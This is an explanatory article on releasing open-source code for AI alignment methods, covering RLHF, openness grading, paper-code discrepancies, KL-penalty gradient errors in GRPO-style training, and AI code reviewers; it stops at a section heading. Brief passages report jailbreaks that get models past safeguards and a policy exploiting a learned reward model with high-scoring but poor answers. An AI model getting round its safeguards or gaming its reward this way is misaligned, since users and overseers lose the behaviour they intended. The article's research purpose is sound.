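# Open-source reference implementations of AI alignment methods: release risks, code review and independent audit

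## What is released when an alignment method ships with code

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend. An alignment method is a procedure for doing so, such as training a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call a method a framework when it combines several procedures. They usually present a method in a paper, and some also publish the code that implements it, occasionally with the data, trained models and tests.

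Outsiders can use this material in several ways. They can try to reproduce the reported result with the original code and data, or replicate it with newly written code or new data. They can also run an outside test, in which people who did not build the method test a property its developers claim for it. An independent audit is a more formal, structured examination of a developer's claims by outsiders whose pay and access do not depend on the verdict. But publication also gives the material to people who mean harm. This danger is usually measured as marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what was possible without it.

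### Reference implementations in software and in alignment

A reference implementation is code that its authors publish as the standard working example of a method, for comparison with other versions. The term comes from software standards. The glossary entry *Reference Implementation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the version used as the definitive interpretation of a standard's requirements. Engineers use it to show that the standard can be implemented and to check the tools that test other programs, so it need not be good enough to sell.

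Gray, Goldfine and colleagues add in *Conformance Testing*, a NIST guide, that a reference implementation conforms to its standard by definition. Other implementations have to pass tests based on written requirements, so conformance testing is impossible where a standard does not specify its criteria. An error proves that a program does not conform, but even with good criteria, a run without errors only raises confidence that it does. Many and varied inputs raise that confidence further.

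Alignment methods rarely come with a standard that specifies what another implementation must do to count as the same method. The closest thing is the paper, which describes the method in ordinary prose with a few equations and seldom lists these requirements. If the paper and the code conflict in a way that matters (a paper-code discrepancy), there is no agreed rule for which of them defines the method.

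An alignment paper typically claims that a trained model behaves in a certain way. Unlike the claim that a program reads a file format correctly, this depends on more than the code. It also depends on the starting model, the data, the people who labelled the data and the random numbers drawn during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same penalty setting but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. Similarly trained models can also differ in their vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards against giving harmful help. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports experiments in which a jailbreak that broke one model could fail on another whose initial training had followed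 the same data recipe in a separate run. A model trained by faithfully following a published recipe can therefore still need its own testing.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference. Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to GPT-2, an early language model, and the method's parts are easy to see in their version.

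The researchers began with a model, ρ, already trained to continue text. For a prompt *x*, ρ generated four answers, and a paid labeller picked the best one. They asked for a choice because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores.

These choices train a reward model *r*, a second model that gives any answer *y* a score. It turns scores into a predicted probability that the labeller picks answer *b*:

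$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Training adjusts *r* to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For example, if one answer scores one point above three others that are tied, the formula gives it about a 48% chance of being chosen.

The model that the researchers actually want to improve is the policy, π, so called because it amounts to a probability distribution over answers. It starts as a copy of ρ. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. The aim is to maximise

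$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

where *D* is the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/ρ(*y*|*x*)) over the policy's own answers, and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under ρ loses 2.3β from its reward, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

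The penalty keeps the policy close to ρ. The reward model learned from answers of the sort ρ gives, so its scores mean little far from ρ, and an unconstrained policy would find answers that score well but read badly. In the experiments, looser limits brought higher reward and less natural text. In the writing-style tasks, the labellers judged style alone, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they let β vary during training to hold the policy at a chosen distance from ρ. An outsider therefore needs to know how the researchers set β, as well as the formula, to know the full objective.

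Researchers can gather the comparisons offline or online. In offline collection, every answer the labellers see comes from ρ. In online collection, the researchers keep gathering comparisons of the policy's answers as it changes, and retrain the reward model as they go, 19 more times in this case.

### What each part of a release lets outsiders check

A full release of a method like this has about eight parts, and most releases leave some out.

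Written principles, such as a charter, a "constitution" or instructions to labellers, set down how the model should behave. Outsiders need them to tell a defect from a design choice. The details matter more than the headline values, because a list of values doesn't show which ones take priority at each stage. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that OpenAI told the labellers for its 2022 InstructGPT model to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

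Training code shows the steps as the authors ran them, including settings that the paper omits. Reviewers can compare the code with the paper and look for discrepancies, such as an error in the KL penalty that changes the training objective. They cannot tell from the code alone how the resulting model behaves, and rerunning the code may be too expensive. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, points out that a fully reproducible pipeline can cost more than a small research group can pay.

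Preference data record which answers people chose, so they show what the labellers rewarded. For its summarisation tasks, OpenAI told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing against copying. The company's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the labellers came to favour summaries copied straight from the source, and that the model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's news summaries were new, against 96.7% in the human-written ones. Reading the code would not have revealed this, because the code worked as intended. Without the preference data, an outsider cannot tell a fault in the method from a fault in the labels.

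Releasing the reward model separately is useful because outsiders can test it on their own texts and look for any it scores too highly. Without it, they must guess at the scoring from the finished policy or use the preference data to train a substitute, which may not resemble the original. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model, so there is none to release.

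Trained weights are the numbers that training produces. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can run and modify the model. Outsiders can then make the most direct check, which is to test the model's behaviour on a copy that the developer cannot quietly change. They can also measure tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives changes to the model. Without the weights, outsiders depend on whatever access the developer grants. But weights don't record how they were produced, so someone who has only the final set cannot tell which stage of training led to a given behaviour.

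A test suite contains the prompts and scoring code behind the reported numbers. Without it, an outsider who gets a different score cannot tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. The suite also needs checking, for example by running it on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to see whether the flaw shows up.

Run logs record what happened during training, such as the reward and the KL divergence at each step. Someone who reruns the code can use them to see where the new run starts to differ from the original. Because runs differ so much by seed, logs of all the runs would also show whether the authors reported a typical result or their best, which readers can't tell from the final weights.

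The licence determines what outsiders may lawfully do with the rest of the release. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. Outsiders can download such files but have no clear permission to modify or share them.

### Grading how complete a release is

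White and colleagues' framework sorts releases by completeness. It groups 17 components, a few of them optional, into three classes, and each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer adds | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and data | Study, modify, build on and redistribute the model |
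| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, plus evaluation data | Test the developer's assertions and debug the code |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code and intermediate weights | Reproduce the model and inspect it at each stage of training |

A release does not qualify for a class if the developer leaves out a required component or puts one under a licence that restricts use. White and colleagues make an exception for training data, which they accept in Class I under any licence or none. They recommend training logs but do not require them. They also argue that weights are data, so software licences fit them badly.

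The framework has some gaps for alignment work. It helpfully requires training code to include any reinforcement learning code, but its 17 components do not mention written principles or a reward model. A developer could reach Class I without publishing anything about how the model should behave. A class also does not certify safety, which White and colleagues place outside their scope. Developers grade themselves, though other people may dispute the result as a check.

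### OpenAI's 2019 release

Ziegler and colleagues published code with their paper, so this early RLHF release can be measured against the list. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The public code covers reward modelling and fine-tuning, but it supports only offline data collection and a smaller model of 124 million parameters. The team also released some of the human labels and fine-tuned versions of the small model. An appendix to the paper describes the instructions to labellers. The code repository, OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, has the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI has since marked the repository as an archive and warns that the code may no longer work.

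The company did not release the fine-tuned 774-million-parameter models, the online collection system or the remaining labels. How much this matters depends on which result one wants to check. For the writing-style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough and offline collection did about as well as online, with labellers splitting 50–50 between the two on positive sentiment and 48–52 on vivid description. The public code therefore implements essentially the method behind those results, on a smaller model. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and on a set of Reddit posts labellers preferred the online-trained policy to the offline one 71% of the time, but nobody can rerun the online version from the public code.

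The labels rank text from runs of the larger model, so anyone who uses them with the public code trains a reward model on one model's writing and applies it to another's. They are also noisy. On four-way choices, where chance agreement is 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the Reddit summaries. The set is also incomplete, which makes it a weak basis for judging what the model learned from the full set.

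This release doesn't fit neatly into White and colleagues' classes. It includes training code, which is a Class II component, and some of the training data, which is a Class I component. But it doesn't qualify as a Class III release of the paper's main model, because it lacks the final weights.

### What developers disclose now

OpenAI released more in 2019 than was usual later. Chalkidis examined the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, Chalkidis asked ten questions, including who chose the objectives, how the developer ranks them when they conflict, who the labellers were, and whether the preference data was published.

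The one clear release of comparison data was Anthropic's, which included about 160,000 comparisons with its 2022 research on helpful and harmless assistants. OpenAI had also published comparisons, but from two projects that preceded its GPT assistants. Only OpenAI's InstructGPT team shared its full labelling guidelines. For half of the model families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had decided on the objectives. Most of the usable detail dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 to 4 and found high-quality information only in early GPT, Claude and Llama documents. Later documents gave less of it or none.

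Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy, the obvious explanation, but gives more weight to three others: developers now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have little new to report on human feedback, and they increasingly train on data that models generate. Public documents can't show which explanation is right. If the last one is, outsiders now need to know which model did the judging and what instructions it had.

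The survey stops in September 2025 and leaves out projects that aim at full openness. Broader measures give similar results for the large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosures and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes in the scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. Those changes less easily explain the results on the 34 indicators about how companies build their models, which include data, computing power and access to training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 points on these indicators. Publishing weights did not guarantee openness about anything else, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish theirs and averaged 30 out of 100 overall. A more recent audit, *What Carries Forward?*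 (2026), covers 41 model releases from 17 families but excludes preference training and reinforcement learning, so it cannot be used to update Chalkidis's findings.

Publicly funded projects now release far more. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from a group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The group published a charter of values, the training code, the training data, the scored answers and the preference pairs built from them, the evaluation code, and the weights after each main stage of training. The report also includes the rubrics for judging the answers. The release covers nearly every part on the list above, though there is no reward model to publish because DPO does not train one.

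The Apertus weights carry the open Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads them must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. White and colleagues deny a class to releases that impose such conditions, so it is debatable whether Apertus qualifies for any class. This hardly matters for checking an alignment method. The weights from each training stage matter much more, because the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the charter in a separate final stage, and anyone can run the versions from before and after that stage to measure what it changed. The 70-billion-parameter model skipped this stage, so a good result on the smaller model is no evidence that the larger one follows the charter equally well.

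## How code departs from the method it is meant to carry out

When a paper and its training code are both released, outsiders can compare the two, which sometimes conflict. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gathers such conflicts into a dataset for testing AI reviewers. It defines a paper-code discrepancy as a semantic conflict between the published method and its implementation, so that running the code does not carry out the method as reported. The conflict must be meaningful, changing the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. A discrepancy can take three forms.

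| Type | Meaning | Real cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | 51 | According to the paper, a model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the highest score instead, so one correct answer counts as full confidence. |
| Paper omission | The code has an important component that the paper leaves out | 29 | The code squeezes two adjustment factors into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper does not mention. |
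| Code omission | The code lacks a step that the paper describes | 12 | According to the paper, an image classifier learns from original and generated images. The released code trains it on generated images only. |

The definition leaves out bugs unrelated to the paper's description, routine engineering, and default settings that differ from the paper's if users can change them. These exclusions make sense for a dataset about papers, but someone checking an alignment method has to count plain bugs and wrong defaults too, because they change the trained model just as much.

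### Where the 92 real cases came from

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues (public bug reports and questions) from 1,890 GitHub repositories linked to papers. They used a small language model to pick out 232 issues that seemed to report a discrepancy between paper and code, and kept 59 after reading them. They also took 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper, used GPT-5 to extract 132 possible discrepancies, and kept 65. Two AI models then checked every case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 cases from 72 papers, with 42 cases from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction reports.

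About a quarter of the cases affect the algorithm, meaning its core logic or the order of its steps. Another 24% affect the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The rest concern the model's architecture, the data, the training schedule or the evaluation. In one of the loss cases, the loss was meant to penalise negative values of a quantity, but the code penalised positive ones. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2019, when a bug flipped the sign of its reward.

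The dataset contains only discrepancies that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. It does suggest that a reported discrepancy is rarely the only one. When the researchers examined 20 of the papers closely, they counted 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper, by combining the known cases with others that AI models had found and they had confirmed. Most need not involve misconduct. One person may write the code and another the paper, authors simplify the text for readability, and late changes to the code don't always reach the manuscript.

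### How a KL penalty can fail to penalise

A patient reader could find the mismatch in each of these cases by comparing the paper with the code. The KL penalty in RLHF has gone wrong in a way that is harder to see.

The penalty in the RLHF objective is β·KL(π, ρ), where π is the policy and ρ the starting model. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for a language model, since that would mean summing over every possible answer. Programs instead estimate it from answers that the policy has just given. Three estimates are common, and researchers call them K1, K2 and K3:

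$$K1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\qquad K2=\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)^2\qquad K3=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}+\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

K1, the plain estimate, is unbiased because its average over the policy's answers is exactly the divergence, but it is noisy. K3, the variance-reduced estimate, adds ρ/π − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's answers, because the average of ρ/π is the sum of ρ over all answers, which is 1. K3 is therefore also unbiased, and it is usually less noisy than K1. K2, the squared estimate, is biased but close to the right value when the two models are similar.

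Training needs the gradient of the divergence, not just its value. The gradient is the rate at which the divergence changes as each of the policy's parameters changes. Many programs put an estimate of the divergence into the loss and let software differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is unbiased.

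The trouble is that changing the policy has two effects on the divergence. It changes the estimate for each answer, and it changes how often each answer comes up. For any unbiased estimate *k*, the product rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Software that differentiates the estimate computes only the left-hand term, because it treats the sampled answers as fixed data. A program gets the right-hand term by subtracting the estimate from each answer's reward, as OpenAI's 2019 method did with K1, and letting the reinforcement learning algorithm shift probability away from heavily penalised answers. So whether a programmer puts the estimate in the loss or in the reward determines which term the program computes.

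Take K1 in the loss. The starting model is fixed, so the gradient of K1 is just the gradient of log π(*y*), and its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

When K1 is used as a penalty in the loss, its effects on different answers cancel out on average, because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty only adds noise, however large β is. K1 does give the correct gradient when it is used in the reward, because the term the program leaves out equals zero.

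With K3 in the loss, the extra ρ/π makes a difference. Its gradient is −(ρ/π)∇log π, and averaging over the policy's answers gives

$$-\sum_y\rho(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version the reverse KL, and others call it the forward KL.) The pull towards the starting model comes entirely from the term included to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the pull λ times as strong, so it disappears at λ = 0.

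Unlike the other estimates, K2 gives a slightly wrong value for the divergence, but its derivative, log(π/ρ)∇log π, averages to exactly the right gradient. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that programmers chose their estimates by how well they measure the divergence and overlooked that the term has to work as a loss.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. The divergence is

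$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.193$$

The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A. Raising it slightly raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 0.8. K1 is 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, so the true gradient is

$$0.8\times0.470\times0.2+0.2\times(-0.916)\times(-0.8)=0.222$$

It is positive, so making A even more likely would increase the penalty, and training should push A back towards 0.5.

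Using K1 in the loss gives an expected gradient of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Using K3 gives −0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.30, which has the right direction but is about a third too large.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse. K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so the larger penalty falls on B, which the policy already gives too rarely. The gradient is −0.078, so training moves the policy further from the starting model. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, since 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

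K3 in the loss can also be too weak. Suppose the starting model gave A only 1% of the time and the policy now gives it 50% of the time. The true gradient is then 1.15, but K3 in the loss gives 0.49. In the correct gradient, the push against an answer grows with log(π/ρ). With K3 in the loss, the push is 1 − ρ/π, apart from a constant that averages out, so it never exceeds 1. Liu describes this version as a first-order approximation of the correct loss, and it is a good one while π and ρ are close. But for an answer that the policy has made 1,000 times as likely, the correct push is 6.9 and the approximation is 0.999. The approximation falls furthest short on answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given, which are the ones an RLHF penalty needs to discourage.

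The error also changes the policy that training leads to. Tang and Munos give the best policy under each objective. The best policy under the intended objective is proportional to ρ(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β), where *r* is the reward. Under the swapped objective, it is βρ(*y*)/(*c* − *r*(*y*)), where *c* makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, and the starting model gives them equally often. With β = 1, the intended policy gives B 27% of the time and the swapped one 29%, a small difference. With β = 0.1, the figures are about 0.005% and nearly 5%.

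A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and programs commonly compute a penalty for each token and add up the penalties. Differentiating each token's penalty separately leaves out the effect of early tokens on which tokens come later. Tang and Munos show that, even with the correct formula for each token, the result is only part of the gradient for the whole answer.

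Their experiments suggest that this matters mainly when the two models being compared are far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems under a light penalty (β = 0.001), and K3 in the loss traded reward against divergence about as well as the correct per-token gradient did. The policy had stayed close to its starting point, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

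### Which projects had the problem, and what changed

Tang and Munos say the errors might affect two widely used open-source projects, Hugging Face's TRL library and the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct training code. They also point to the published pseudocode for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 reasoning model. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt and includes K3 in the loss.

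GRPO is therefore hard to classify as a paper-code discrepancy. The code uses the K3 formula given in the paper, but it does not carry out the stated aim of penalising KL(π, ρ). Some researchers defend the result as a legitimate design, since KL(ρ, π) is also a good measure of distance. Tang and Munos call it a bug. The defence would be stronger if KL(ρ, π) had been the stated objective. Someone who correctly implements the objective in the paper will train towards a different policy from someone who uses the GRPO code.

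Users of Open Instruct had run into the problem months before Tang and Munos published. In January 2025, project developer vwxyzjn (2025) reported on GitHub, in *GRPO implementation update*, that a run with a supposed fix to the KL penalty had drifted even further than the earlier, incorrect one. Another user replied that K1 has the wrong gradient when placed in the loss. The developer then compared four estimates, none of which seemed to control the divergence, but realized the next day that every run had used K1 because the option that selects the estimate had been left out. In the corrected comparison, K2, K3 and a version of K1 with its gradient repaired behaved reasonably, while with plain K1 a larger penalty produced a larger divergence. A third participant then pointed out that K3's gradient is also biased. The participants agreed that K2 was the more principled choice for training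 but recorded no decision to switch.

This case shows the value of open code, since outsiders diagnosed a fault that the project's own developer had only seen as a strange graph. It also shows how easily a test can go wrong, because a forgotten setting made it look for a day as if no estimate worked.

TRL mostly avoids the issue. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the loss still includes K3, but β is 0 by default, so the penalty is off unless the user turns it on. Hugging Face cites several studies that found the penalty inessential for GRPO. TRL also has an optional bias correction for the KL term, which is off by default. However, the recipe for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001 and leaves the correction off, so anyone who follows it trains with the biased penalty.

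Switching off the KL penalty may be fine for mathematics problems with checkable answers. It is riskier with a learned reward model, and a user who trains against one and keeps the default has no penalty. Baumgärtner and Gurevych would not count this as a discrepancy, because the user can change the setting.

The choice of estimate has sometimes been irrelevant in Open Instruct's own runs too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a public run that applied GRPO to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to 0.

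Other projects have tended to offer fixes as optional settings. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, part of the documentation for nano-verl, a relative of the verl library, lists settings called "k1+" and "k3+" that report the usual estimate but train with K2's gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same combination for K3 and notes that K2's gradient is biased when the answers come from an older version of the policy. A paper that says only "we used a KL penalty" therefore omits the details a reader most needs: which estimate was used, where it was applied, and the value of β.

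### What happens when people train with the wrong gradient

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The runs were on-policy, meaning each update used answers from the current policy. The table shows their results beside the gradients from the two-answer example.

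| Configuration | Gradient in the example (correct: 0.222) | Unbiased gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss should work like training with no penalty, and it did in the stable runs. In other runs, its noise seems to have destabilized training, and Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every setting.

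K3 in the loss is the troubling case for code reviewers because its gradient is biased but its training curves looked healthy. A smooth run therefore does not show that the code is faithful to the objective. With β at 0.05, Qwen models trained with K1 in the reward scored an average of 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, than those trained with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. K3 in both the reward and the loss, which is also unbiased, beat K3 in the loss alone too, so the gap can't be explained simply by K1 being the better estimate.

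K3's stability in the loss may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that K3 in the loss caused severe instability and sudden gradient spikes in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. K2 was steady in the same experiments. The ρ/π term in K3 can become very large when π is small, and the paper applied K3 to whole sequences.

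To save time, many large training runs generate answers with an older copy of the policy while the newer one trains. This makes them off-policy, and none of the four configurations then has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues tested off-policy training with Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle. Even with biased gradients, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable, while runs with no penalty or with either of the other two configurations did not stay stable.

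These experiments are limited as evidence about alignment because they mostly measure accuracy on problems with checkable answers. The penalty is meant to keep a policy from exploiting a learned reward model, not to improve accuracy, and a mathematics score does not measure how well it does that. A larger β generally made the models less accurate, and in a further test on predicting the behaviour of code, the model trained without any penalty did best.

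Measuring the divergence itself during training is a more telling check. Shah and colleagues tracked KL(ρ, π) for Qwen and found that it stayed lower with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward, as expected from the derivation. They say this does not explain the difference in accuracy. But if the developer releases weights from several points in training, outsiders could measure both KL(ρ, π) and KL(π, ρ) and get a good idea of which penalty a program actually applies.

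### How well AI reviewers find discrepancies

Human reviewers rarely have time to check a whole repository against its paper, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI models. Unlike searching code for security flaws, which AI tools also do, this task requires understanding what the authors intended as well as what the code does.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Another model judged whether the list included the known discrepancy. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). They did better on cases from GitHub (59.5%) than on those from reproduction reports (36%). Half of the reproduction-report cases are paper omissions, the hardest type to find, because the reviewer can't learn from the paper what to look for and the code is full of details that no paper needs to mention.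 Performance also fell as the papers and repositories got longer.

The discrepancies that the models reported were often real. In a check of 224 reports that did not match any known case, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were valid, but only 67% of those from GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model, were. These models are therefore useful for finding problems, but a review that finds none is weak evidence that the code is faithful to the method. A person can check a false alarm and dismiss it, whereas a missed discrepancy leaves readers with unearned confidence in the code.

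The scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. When the researchers withheld the paper, the top eight models still found about a fifth of the real cases, either from descriptions in the repository or from memory.

By September 2026 a system of several cooperating AI agents had done much better. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model tends to start from a claim in the paper and look for the matching code, so it overlooks code that the paper never mentions. Their system also has agents that pick out notable parts of the code and look for them in the paper.

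Doing this naively finds more discrepancies but also raises more false alarms. A paper may describe a step in general terms that several implementations would satisfy, and an agent may assume one of them and flag code that uses another. Agents that start from the code tend to report trivial details. Dude handles vague descriptions by having a paper agent and a code agent negotiate, usually for no more than two rounds, over what the text requires. To reduce trivial reports, it filters out code that has little to do with the paper's contribution.

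On the 92 real cases, using GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Reviewer | Known cases found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents, without negotiation or filtering | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Precision here is the share of reports that were correct, not counting valid discrepancies missing from the dataset. Dude avoided the loss of precision while using only 7% more text than the single model. Its biggest gains over single models were on paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points across four underlying models.

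The jump from 46.7% to 80.4% isn't all due to the new design. A single GPT-5.4 model already reached 58.7%, and the two studies used different judges. The 92 cases and many of the GitHub issues behind them are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of the answers. A test on 20 recent conference papers gives some reassurance. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single model and 46 and 21 for the naive team of agents. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain, so the test cannot show how many Dude missed. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 might well do better, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues could not afford to run every comparison on them.

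Both studies score reviewers on finding conflicts between a paper and its code. GRPO's penalty would pass that comparison because its paper and code use the same formula. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to do a calculation, which can be as small as running the penalty code on the two-answer example, averaging over many samples, and checking whether the gradient comes out at 0.222.

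## Rerunning and rebuilding published results

Reading code can reveal a conflict with the paper, but outsiders have to run the code to learn whether it gives the reported result. If they get the same number, they know that the code produces it and that the release is complete enough to run, but they have also repeated any mistake the authors made. For example, someone who reruns a GRPO program with a biased KL penalty should get much the same training curves as the authors did, because the rerun has the same bias.

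If a replication with new code or new data matches the original result, that is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the original code, because a second team is unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the original result may be fragile, the paper may omit an important step, or the second team may have made a mistake.

Neither check can show that the number measures alignment. A badly designed test can give the same misleading score every time anyone runs it.

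### Rerunning OpenAI's 2019 code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to rerun OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and rebuild it in PyTorch, a newer software library. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used.

After four years, the original code was hard to run. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupt or missing, so the team substituted similar datasets. The code also relied on an old version of the TensorFlow library that did not work with newer graphics chips, and it needed more memory than most older chips had. The only working setup the team found was eight Nvidia V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour.

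On the two writing-style tasks, the new program's learning curves (reward and other measures over the course of training) almost exactly matched those of the old one. This shows that the two programs behave alike, but it doesn't quite confirm the numbers OpenAI published, because some of the data had changed.

Getting the curves to match took some detective work. The team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and fed them to its own, so that any remaining difference had to come from the code. One culprit was Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each change by a measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant, ε, which keeps the division from blowing up. TensorFlow adds ε as it is. PyTorch in effect multiplies it by

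$$\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far and β₂ is a setting of Adam's, usually 0.999, that has nothing to do with the KL penalty. At the first step this factor is about 0.03, so PyTorch divides by a smaller number and changes the model more. Early in training, the updates moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL divergence, as OpenAI's program had. A TensorFlow-style version of Adam removed the gap.

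The difference hardly affected the final performance of the smallest GPT-2 model. With the largest, the divergence from the starting model spiked as high as 17.5 in one run, although the target was 6. Someone reading a paper that reports using Adam and gives the value of ε would not learn of the difference.

Programs divide a model's raw scores for each token by a number called the temperature to control how varied its answers are. OpenAI's code also did this when calculating the probabilities used in the KL penalty. When the team left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

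The team made little progress on summarisation. One training run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the team had difficulty reproducing the copying behaviour that OpenAI had reported, so this attempt didn't confirm one of the most instructive findings of the 2019 work.

### Rebuilding the summarisation work

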